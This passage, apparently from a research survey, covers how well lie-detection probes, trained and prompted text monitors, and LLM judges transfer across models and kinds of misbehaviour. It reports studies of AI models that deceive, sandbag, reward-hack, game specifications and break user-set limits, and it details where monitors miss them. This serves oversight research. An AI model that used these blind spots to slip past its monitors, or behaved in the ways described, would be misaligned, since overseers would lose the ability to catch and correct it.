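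All the lies followed the same role-play instructions, so Nyoma added a bluffing game in which the model has to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of lie in one model family and tested on the other kind in a different family averaged 0.821.

Prompt length could explain some of this success. Lying prompts contain extra instructions, and in a related test on one model they averaged about 73 tokens, compared with 43 for honest prompts. A probe that only separated long prompts from short ones would have looked like a lie detector in all three families. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to equal length, transfer scores between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained high, at 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving Phi-3 failed or reversed, and the Qwen-to-Phi-3 score fell from 0.96 to near 0.

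A score near 0 means that nearly every honest answer ranked above nearly every lie. If the probe had relied only on length, making the lengths equal should have left the score at about 0.5, so the filler itself probably disturbed Phi-3. Direct evidence for this is that, after padding, the distance between honest answers and lies was 0.35 in Phi-3 and about 0.10 in the other two models. But this doesn't rule out that length contributed to the original score of 0.96. Nyoma calls the case unresolved and proposes a test that uses only the answer's tokens.

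Results on larger models have been similarly surprising, even when researchers rebuilt the detector for each model. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) had four models play deceptive and honest characters, and used the difference between each model's average activations in the two roles as a lie detector. Its mean AUROC on a set of lie-detection tests was 0.899 on Llama-3.3-70B, 0.900 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.762 on Mistral-Small-24B, but 0.441 on Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen had often dropped out of character, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until it stayed fully in role as often as Llama did. The detector still did worse on Qwen than an ordinary probe.

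*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes another mismatch, in a team's investigation of models that might be sandbagging (doing badly on purpose). Deception probes gave clearly raised scores on one sandbagging model, Cedar. On another, Oak, their scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had received the password that restored its full performance.

### Which lies the detectors miss

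A probe can fail on a new kind of lie even when the model stays the same. In a 2026 test, five Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters read responses that Llama-3.3-70B had written to role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging scenarios. Each model had its own probes. On the kind of scenario they were trained on, the probes averaged between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model. Their average on other kinds was 0.468 over 30 combinations. Probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging backward in all five models, with scores from 0.157 to 0.273.

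Format probably contributed to that reversal, since the role-play examples were free dialogue and the sandbagging examples were multiple-choice answers. The models were also processing lies that they hadn't generated.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues built in 2025, avoids the second problem. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, and each model is tested on its own. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on simpler lies and tested them on four kinds from the benchmark. These are the results for logistic regression on Mistral-Small-24B, next to a probe that learned from the same kind of lie:

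| Kind of lie | Simpler lies, early layer | Simpler lies, later layer | Same kind of lie, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

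The last column shows that the information was present, but the probes in the other columns had learned a direction that didn't match it. For denials of hazardous knowledge, the direction they learned was nearly the opposite.

These denials can be worded exactly like honest replies. On Llama-3.3-70B, 78 lies and 112 honest replies consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," so a monitor that saw only the reply could not tell them apart. Al Zami and colleagues built a probe for this case by comparing questions that the model can answer with questions that nobody can answer, such as unrecorded details of real places. They added the same scripted denial after every question so that the probe couldn't learn from the wording of the reply.

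The next table compares this probe with random directions, which can score above 0.5 here because the lies and the honest denials answer different questions.

| Model | Knowledge probe | Score that 2.5% of random directions exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The probe clearly beat chance on two models but barely did on Qwen. The Gemma result is based on only 34 lies, too few to be conclusive.

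The layer a probe reads can matter as much as its training data. On Llama-3.3-70B, a standard probe scored 0.109 on denials of hazardous knowledge when it read a layer a quarter of the way through the model, and 0.936 when it read one halfway through. Yet at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, the halfway-layer probe detected none of the 139 lies.

Detectors also have trouble with models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues fitted several detectors separately to each model. One was a widely copied probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, trained on statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. Another read the model's activations while it answered "did you lie?", and a third used Pacchiardi's set of unrelated questions. Across 31 open models, every detector caught prompted lies better in more capable models. The table compares results on prompted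 lies with results on model organisms, the models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
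| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe still ranked responses fairly well but lost nearly all its accuracy, so the threshold caused some of the damage. To find what caused the rest, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models, with no special training, to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so this kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The "did you lie?" probe returned to 0.85, so the training probably caused its earlier drop.

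### What the probes learn instead of lying

Many probes seem to learn something that merely accompanies lying in their training data. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with 15 characters who hold false beliefs, including a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. Normally, each false answer follows the character's prompt and each true answer follows an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting which prompt was used. In a stricter version, both answers follow the character's prompt.

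They also tested obedience. In one example, the model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. The table shows how well four probes on Llama-3.3-70B ranked true answers above false ones.

| Probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honest or deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
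| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe from this study | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

DolusChat's training data already pairs true and false replies to the same prompt, which may be why it still worked in the stricter version. But it failed the obedience test almost completely, apparently because it had learned to treat disobedience as a sign of lying.

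The new probe was trained on simple facts and on questions that the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, so obedience no longer coincided with truth. That training makes its perfect score on the obedience test unsurprising, so its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence. It also scored at least 0.900 on the study's two Gemma models with both prompt arrangements.

The shortcuts can differ between models. On Gemma 4, the "did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test almost perfectly, yet it scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. Fixing the shortcuts that researchers find in one model may therefore leave different ones in another.

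### Looking for a more general signal

If probes fail because they rely on the wrong directions, choosing better directions should help. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained probes on role-play lies and split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which those examples varied most.

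They first used labeled examples of the new kind of lie to pick the best 8 to 15 components, but still fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. This raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.929 for false reports about insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging. The role-play data contained directions that generalize, but the ordinary probe gave most of its weight to others. Alpman and Altun saw a similar pattern between models, where probes tuned closely to their source transferred worse.

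A monitor for unknown lies has no such labels. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the examples at each end of every component and judge whether the contrast would generalize. A probe on the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78% of the gap, and 0.662 on sandbagging, closing 25%. The sandbagging baseline was also much better than the 0.157 from the earlier five-model test on the same model, perhaps partly because Yoo and Skapars read a deeper layer.

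Natarajan and colleagues wrote separate training prompts for concealment, bluffing, evasion and other kinds of deception instead of seeking a universal probe. They tested the resulting probes on Gemma-2-9B, where the choice of prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The figure was 71.0% in a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B. A generic probe averaged 0.689 over ten datasets. Replacing it with the best single probe raised the average by 0.032, while picking the best specialized probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108. For lies told under pressure, the specialized probe raised the score from 0.374 to 0.697.

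But they picked the best performers after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. Tests on artificial data suggest that a developer who knew the kind of deception in advance could come close to it. Running many specialized probes together would also cause more false alarms, as checking many steps does.

Probes can also detect smaller steps in the model's thinking. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* breaks misaligned behavior into 18 indicators and trains linear probes to detect them in multi-turn conversations. On new benchmarks covering five kinds of misbehavior, the probes scored 0.935 on average, matched a strong AI judge and rarely flagged ordinary conversations. This is the most encouraging result for generalization to new situations, though it doesn't test whether a probe transfers to another model. *AgentDecept* (2026) extends the method to agents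 that use tools, with separate targets for falsification, concealment and equivocation.

### A new model or a new kind of lie

The evidence suggests that detectors transfer less well to a new kind of deception than to a new model family. Nyoma's experiment offers the most direct comparison because it varied both. Its probes averaged 0.933 when only the model family changed and 0.873 when only the way of eliciting the lie changed. Pacchiardi's detector likewise did slightly worse on goal-directed lies from GPT-3.5, the model it was built on, than on instructed lies from Alpaca and Vicuna.

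The larger models provide stronger evidence. Moustafa and colleagues tested every probe on the model it was trained on, so a change of model can't explain a score of 0.13. Retraining on a new model, the usual remedy for failed transfer, wouldn't have helped. Improving the score would have required examples of the right kind of lie or a better choice of directions.

A detector can still fail when the model changes. The detectors that failed on Qwen2.5-72B and Oak had worked elsewhere. Nyoma's comparison covers only models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the studies of larger models built new probes for each model instead of transferring them between families.

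The models were also instructed to tell most of the lies in these experiments. Even in Nyoma's bluffing game, where the model invents the lie, the prompt tells it to deceive. Under social pressure but with no instruction to deceive, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave in on only 1 of 27 facts it knew.

Luikham compared spontaneous and instructed lies on Llama-3.1-70B, eliciting the spontaneous ones with scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. Probes trained on instructed lies were much worse at naming the type of deception, correctly identifying only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Spontaneous lies therefore look like the better training data,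 but they are harder to collect because the model has to lie without being told to and someone has to recognize that it did.

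## Text monitors facing models they were not built on

A text monitor can process a new model's transcripts directly because every model writes text. It may still misjudge them, and the risk depends on how the monitor was built.

A prompted monitor is an ordinary language model with instructions about what to look for. Nobody has fitted its weights to one model's misbehavior, so strictly speaking it has no source model, but people write its instructions and choose its threshold while looking at some model's transcripts. A trained monitor has weights that a developer adjusted on labeled transcripts from particular models.

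A monitor trained on one model's outputs can come to rely on phrases that model often uses, if they happen to accompany its misbehavior. A monitor trained on short chat replies may also do badly on long logs of tool calls, and one trained only on examples of deleted tests may not detect hard-coded answers.

A monitor may also depend on the reasoning habits of the model it was trained on. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a written set of rules, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. This version argued that its rules didn't apply before giving 92% of its harmful answers. The original model, given the same rewards, did so for only 34% and often gave no justification. A monitor trained on the first version could learn to look for these arguments, and would then find fewer of them in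 the second.

### A detector that learned style

The simplest text detectors show the vocabulary problem most clearly. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, April 2026) tested one that only counts words and short phrases, giving more weight to those that are rare across the whole collection. Logistic regression then turns the weighted counts into a score for whether a reply is a successful jailbreak. Four small models wrote the replies, with three attempts at each prompt.

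| Trained on replies from | Tested on replies from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.95 |
| distilgpt2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |

Transfer was best between the two Qwen sizes. Between Qwen and Gemma, it depended on which model the detector was trained on. Luo and Gowda suggest that models with weaker safety training give harmful answers more openly. A detector trained on such a model would learn explicit cues that also work on other models, while one trained on a safer model would have little to learn from. The results for distilgpt2, a small model with weak safety training, fit this explanation, as detectors trained on it scored between 0.62 and 0.82 on the other models.

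The Qwen and Gemma pair contradicts the idea that detectors transfer better when they are trained on models that give harmful answers more often. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave harmful answers more often than Gemma, but the detector trained on Qwen transferred worse.

Chance could easily explain the difference. Gemma produced only four successful jailbreaks on about 200 prompts. Each accounts for a quarter of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the score by 0.25. The 0.82 is just as uncertain, and it is higher than the 0.67 that Luo and Gowda report for what appears to be Gemma's native detector.

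None of the 50 phrases that the detector weighted most heavily toward a jailbreak named anything harmful, and about a third were typical of instructions, such as "start by" and "here are". It wrongly flagged one refusal that went on to list sources of help. The detector may have learned to rely on such phrases because simple rules decided which replies were labeled jailbreaks, and one rule looked for text that resembled instructions. Two Qwen models probably phrase instructions alike, which would explain the 0.95 even if their jailbroken replies shared no sign of harm.

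### What OwlSight learned from DeepSeek's reasoning

A language model can learn more than word counts. The most direct test of whether a trained language-model monitor transfers is OwlSight, which Yan and colleagues built from Qwen3.5-4B and published in October 2026. It reads the task, the chain of thought and a description of what to look for, but not the final answer or the results of tool calls.

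A description applies if the behavior it names shaped the reasoning. A passing mention doesn't count, but a failed attempt at sabotage does. The same chain of thought can get different labels for different descriptions, as when a solution to an arithmetic problem gets a yes for using Euler's theorem and a no for using a binomial expansion. Descriptions come in specific and general versions, such as "leaks this email password" and "leaks private information".

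The eleven categories cover deception, sycophancy, reward hacking, sabotage, sandbagging, hallucination, privacy leaks and jailbreaks, along with three abilities: following instructions, using a named reasoning method and using a named skill. The training set has 17,812 queries about 8,796 chains of thought, and DeepSeek models generated all the chains. A single small model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, generated those for nine categories, and a version of DeepSeek-V4 generated those for reward hacking and sabotage.

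Yan and colleagues score monitors with a measure from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*:

score = 100 × (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 90% of positive cases and clears 80% of negative ones scores 72. One that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and a coin flip scores 25. OwlSight uses a single threshold, chosen on validation data and not changed for new models.

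On the main benchmark, OwlSight averaged 69.6 with specific descriptions and 66.8 with general ones. The best prompted monitor, Qwen3.8-Flash, averaged 68.3 and 55.1.

Yan and colleagues tested transfer on chains of thought from two models absent from the training data, Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash. The table shows scores with specific descriptions. DeepSeek models wrote the reasoning in the standard test for these four behaviors. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash served as prompted monitors for comparison.

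| Behavior | Monitor | Standard test | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | OwlSight | 78.5 | 86.1 | 75.5 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.9 | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| Sycophancy | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.1 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| Using a named skill | OwlSight | 75.9 | 82.1 | 76.0 |
| Using a named skill | GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.5 | 17.7 | 22.0 |
| Using a named skill | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.9 | 17.4 | 22.0 |
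| Using a named method | OwlSight | 65.5 | 62.9 | 64.1 |
| Using a named method | GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
| Using a named method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 30.8 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| Following instructions | OwlSight | 38.8 | 38.1 | 15.4 |
| Following instructions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.1 | 29.4 | 35.8 |
| Following instructions | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.8 | 19.0 | 19.6 |

OwlSight scored almost as well on Kimi as on the standard test. Its score on following instructions was low on both (38.1 on Kimi and 38.8 on the standard test), so the low score on Kimi doesn't indicate a failure of transfer. The task is hard whichever model's reasoning OwlSight reads, because the correct label depends on whether the final answer obeys every instruction, and OwlSight isn't given that answer.

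The monitor's score of 15.4 on GLM reflects a real loss, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored 35.8 using the same reasoning. A score below 25 means the monitor either gave nearly the same verdict every time or was wrong more often than right. For example, flagging 95% of positive cases and clearing 16% of negative ones would give about 15. If the monitor did flag nearly everything, a new threshold might recover much of the loss, but Yan and colleagues don't report the two rates separately.

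The pattern was similar with general descriptions. OwlSight scored 85.0 on Kimi and 87.8 on GLM for sycophancy, but 33.3 and 15.6 for following instructions. Across both kinds of description, it beat the two prompted monitors in 13 of 16 comparisons. The strongest prompted monitors from the main benchmark, Qwen3.8-Flash and xAI's Grok 4.6, weren't in this test, so OwlSight's lead might have been smaller against them.

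Sycophancy is also the only misbehavior among the four behaviors. The main benchmark provides some evidence on other misbehaviors because part of it comes from MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that includes Claude models. OwlSight scored 96.8 on sandbagging by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored 18.0 on reward hacking by Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 with specific descriptions, and 40.9 with general ones.

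The tasks changed along with the models, so the low reward-hacking score can't be attributed to the models alone. The choice of base model also mattered. A version of OwlSight built from Llama-3.2-3B with the same training data scored 40.5 with specific descriptions, compared with 18.0 for the original.

Yan and colleagues also tested the effect of reasoning style separately by rewriting only the chains of thought. Cutting redundant steps lowered the average score by 4 points with specific descriptions and 6 with general ones. Making the signs of each behavior less explicit lowered it by 6 and 10 points, respectively. Differences in wording therefore seem to lower OwlSight's score, but by much less than the 23 points it lost on GLM.

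### New misbehavior for a trained monitor

A new model often misbehaves in new ways. AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, tests how monitors handle new kinds of misbehavior. It has 3,010 cases, half of them misbehavior and half harmless responses to the same requests. The misbehavior ranges from open safety violations to specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose.

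Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained as a monitor on different sets of easily collected examples. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code to 86%. After training on sycophantic answers, the monitor missed few examples of almost every kind of misbehavior, but only because it flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses.

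Training on all 153,581 examples didn't solve the problem. The monitor missed 70% of specification gaming, which it hadn't seen in training, while the untrained model missed 49%. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. A developer who tested only on the types of misbehavior seen in training would have found a clear improvement and deployed a monitor that was worse at catching specification gaming, the least obvious form of cheating.

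In May 2026, Martin and Roger reported a more encouraging result in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* They trained Qwen3 models to answer a classification question with a single token, 1 or 0. One training set contained conversations in which some users sought help with cyberattacks. They tested the models on transcripts of coding agents, some of which had secretly carried out a task nobody requested. Training on the cyberattack conversations improved performance 75% as much as training on agent transcripts did.

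Adding cyberattack examples to a small set of agent transcripts still helped when they outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1. The benefit also persisted with a reworded prompt and with "yes" and "no" in place of 1 and 0. This matters for transfer because a developer with only a few labeled examples from a new model could supplement them with plentiful examples of something similar.

The training also made the monitors follow their prompts less closely. A monitor trained to flag cyberattacks, and told to flag only those, also flagged requests about chemical harm and misinformation. When prompted instead to judge whether the user was French, it still answered yes for the kinds of harmful conversation it had seen in training, although the model had answered correctly before it was trained as a monitor. If a developer rewrote such a monitor's prompt to adapt it to a new model, the monitor might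 still apply the old rule.

OwlSight shows a milder form of this. When Yan and colleagues replaced the description of a sabotaging model's real hidden goal with a description of a different goal, the average score fell only from 1.00 to 0.83. The correct description still scored higher in 99% of pairs, but many thresholds would flag both.

Martin and Roger largely fixed the problem by adding ordinary instruction-following training after the classification training. Mixing the two worked less well because each classification example contributes a single token, while a long answer contributes thousands.

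The two studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. Yang and colleagues counted misses at a fixed yes-or-no verdict. Their full training set also reduced false alarms overall, so the monitor had partly become less likely to flag anything. Martin and Roger mostly used AUROC, which such a shift does not affect. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, also used AUROC when they trained monitors on several collections of reward hacking and tested them on one left out. Training helped on five of the six collections. The first two studies may also disagree because the cyberattack conversations were closer to their test than insecure code is to specification gaming.

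These three studies show how a trained monitor handles new misbehavior or new data, which is part of what changes with a new model. None of them changed only the model that wrote the transcripts.

### Prompted monitors still need a threshold

Prompted monitors are not trained on the task, and the best ones work well on many kinds of data. Quan and colleagues used the same prompt to ask six models for the probability that a response was reward hacking. They tested the models on about 5,000 responses from six public collections. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC, 0.962.

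At a shared threshold of 0.5, the monitors' false positive rates ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano generally gave higher scores, so a higher threshold would have reduced its false positives, but it also had the lowest AUROC, 0.817.

The monitors did worse on long transcripts of agents using tools. On the two collections of such transcripts, the four strongest monitors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate than on the other collections, and the share of reward hacking they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The tasks, lengths, formats and models all differed, so the study doesn't show which difference caused the drop. But a developer who replaces a chat model with an agent would change all of these too.

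*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tested eight prompted judges on agents from five families: Claude, Qwen, Kimi, Gemini and GPT. The agents did penetration testing (authorized hacking to find security weaknesses) on tasks where the easiest route broke a limit the user had set. Before each action, a judge had to decide whether to allow it. Five professional penetration testers labeled all 4,897 actions, and by majority vote 7.7% were violations.

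The best judge, GLM-5.2, had an F1 of 0.66, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.60. Both scored below individual experts, who averaged 0.78 when compared with the majority of the other experts.

Caldwell and colleagues also varied how much context each judge saw. The table shows three judges with three amounts of context: a general list of rules, the rules plus the user's request, and the rules and request plus the agent's earlier actions.

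| Judge | Context | Violations caught | Alarms that were real | Actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Rules | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Rules and request | 79% | 40% | 15.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Rules, request and actions | 87% | 50% | 13.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rules | 0.5% | 40% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rules and request | 81% | 42% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Rules, request and actions | 43% | 58% | 5.6% |
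| GPT-5.4-mini | Rules | 25% | 59% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Rules and request | 87% | 35% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Rules, request and actions | 76% | 28% | 20.6% |

Without the user's request, seven of the eight judges caught almost nothing, because the request contained the limits. Adding more context didn't always help. Seeing the agent's earlier actions improved GLM-5.2 on both measures, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 flag far fewer actions and miss more than half of the violations. Sonnet's implicit threshold had apparently shifted even though its instructions hadn't changed. A new agent that works in longer runs would also give the judge more earlier actions to read, even if its prompt stayed the same.

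### The value of reasoning depends on the model

Many text monitors rely on the chain of thought, and models differ in how much theirs reveals. In January 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that letting monitors see the reasoning raised average catch rates on GPT-5 from 52% to 80%. It made less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which monitors saw only summaries of the reasoning.

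Monitors don't necessarily catch more misbehavior when the chain of thought is longer. In *How does information access affect LLM monitors*, monitors that read only the chain of thought caught more in the non-reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek than in the reasoning versions, even though the non-reasoning versions wrote much less.

Results also depend on the monitor. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from transcripts, Qwen3.5-4B's AUROC rose from 0.779 to 0.849, while Qwen Flash's fell from 0.977 to 0.950. The extra text may have distracted the smaller model.

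A developer can't assume that if reading one model's reasoning helps a monitor, reading the next model's reasoning will help it too. OpenAI now publishes measurements of how easy each new reasoning model is to monitor. They appear in the system card, the safety document it releases with the model, and OpenAI has added them to the cards of several older models.

### How far a good prompt solves the problem

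A capable prompted monitor removes one part of the transfer problem because its weights don't depend on one model's transcripts. It also needs no labeled examples to start, and a developer can revise its instructions in minutes. Results from *RH-Detect* and *ScopeJudge* suggest that prompted monitors work reasonably well across varied agents. But both studies pool results across agents, so a monitor could do well on four model families and badly on a fifth, and readers couldn't tell from the published scores.

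The OwlSight experiment reports results for each model separately, and the scores of its prompted monitors changed more than OwlSight's did. With the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Luna's score for detecting sycophancy fell from 35.9 on the standard test to 4.8 on Kimi, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 29.1 to 77.8. Both monitors answered only "applied" or "not applied", and a score of 4.8 means that Luna gave almost the same answer every time. The cause is probably an implicit threshold that suits one model's reasoning but not another's. OwlSight had the advantage of a threshold chosen on validation data.

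A monitor's instructions can also carry over assumptions from older models. On privacy leaks, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 66.7 when the description named the particular information at risk and 7.5 when it described privacy leaks in general. Grok 4.6 fell from 60.8 to 20.0, while OwlSight, which was trained on both kinds of description, fell only from 75.4 to 64.5. People can only write specific descriptions of misbehavior they expect, and they mostly expect what earlier models did. But GPT-5.6 Luna did not depend on specific wording, averaging about 53 across all eleven categories with either kind of description.

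Prevalence shift also affects prompted judges. When GLM-5.2 saw the request and earlier actions, half of its alarms were correct, with the agent breaking its limits in 7.7% of actions. If a better-behaved agent broke its limits in 1% of actions, only about one alarm in nine would be correct.

A developer can fix many of these problems by rewriting the prompt or resetting the threshold, which is much easier than training a new monitor. A monitor is harder to fix when the new model's misbehavior is less visible. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b and its rule-trained versions for cheating on coding tasks, then ran the same monitors on all of them. The monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the rule-trained versions, mostly because those versions cheated on different tasks, where cheating was harder to spot. All of these models came from the same original, and a developer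 could find the difference only with labeled examples of each one's cheating.

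## Judges that assess work from their own family

Even a prompted judge's accuracy can depend on who wrote the work, especially if the author is the judge itself or a close relative. This situation is common. A coding agent may, for example, review its own changes before a developer accepts them. If the judge turns out to be too lenient, there are four possible explanations:

- Self-preference: the judge favors its own output over an equally good alternative.
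- Family preference: the judge favors the output of related models in the same way.
- Self-attribution bias: the judge rates an identical action more kindly when the action appears to be its own.
- Inability: the judge can't see an error that it would also have made, so it misses that error in anyone's work.

A tester can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | Keep the same | Change | Evidence for it |
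|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The judge, the question and the fact that the answer is wrong | Whether the judge or another model wrote the wrong answer | The judge picks its own wrong answer more often |
| Family preference | The author's answers | The judge's family | The author's relative supports those answers more than other judges do |
| Self-attribution bias | The judge and the exact action | Whether the conversation presents the action as the judge's own | The rating improves when the action seems to be its own |
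| Inability | The judge and the error | The author and the presentation | The judge misses the error every time |

### Self-preference or a hard question

A judge may favor its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that stronger models favor their own work more, but that much of this preference is correct. Judges wrongly favored their own answers mainly on questions they had answered incorrectly. But a judge may be unable to recognize the right answer to such questions, no matter who wrote it.

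In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from uncertainty about hard questions. They took questions where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with a third model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again. They counted only the difference as self-preference. Across 16 models and nine datasets, uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

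The Qwen2.5 judges show a pattern on AlpacaEval that isn't visible in the average. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests, and a panel of other models decided which answers were worse.

| Judge | Chance of voting for its own worse answer | Part due to being the author |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

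Larger judges made this mistake less often, but authorship explained a larger share of it, rising from 13% for the smallest judge to 53% for the largest. Self-preference may therefore account for more of the remaining errors as judges improve, even as total errors fall.

Self-preference may also depend on recognizable prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so the judges saw choices but no prose. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. After the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points.

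Models can favor their own code even when they judge it by objective criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests. They took the share of failed tests that a judge wrongly passed in its own code and divided it by the same share for unrelated models' code. The ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.0 for Gemma-3-27B. They report that the bias remains when they control for difficulty and judge quality. But the ratio doesn't compare a judge's wrong code with another model's wrong code on the same problem, so some of it may still reflect an inability to spot the errors.

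The results also vary by subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.7 on code but 0.9 on medical conversations, where it judged its own work slightly more harshly. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), which covered several subjects, found almost no self-preference in Claude Haiku 4.5, while the other five judges favored their own work.

### Measuring preference for relatives

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family. Four families of open models wrote answers to 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders. No judge was shown its own output.

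The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, where support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counted as half. But this measure also picks up the quality of the answers. We can write the support that judge j gives author c as

P(j, c) = ½ + b(c) + g(j, c)

where b is the author's general quality and g is any extra support from this particular judge. Comparing two authors under one judge leaves b in the result. Comparing two judges on one author cancels it.

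| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from other judges | Gap between judges, same author | Gap between authors, same judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Qwen and Yi are equally biased when the answer's author is held constant. Qwen looks very biased and Yi looks fair in the last column only because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, and it didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues added human quality ratings to the analysis.

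Familiarity probably explains part of the family effect. Judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of text from their own family as to a token from another family. Accounting for this difference reduced the effect by 61% but did not eliminate it, and this evidence is only correlational.

### The same action, presented as the judge's own

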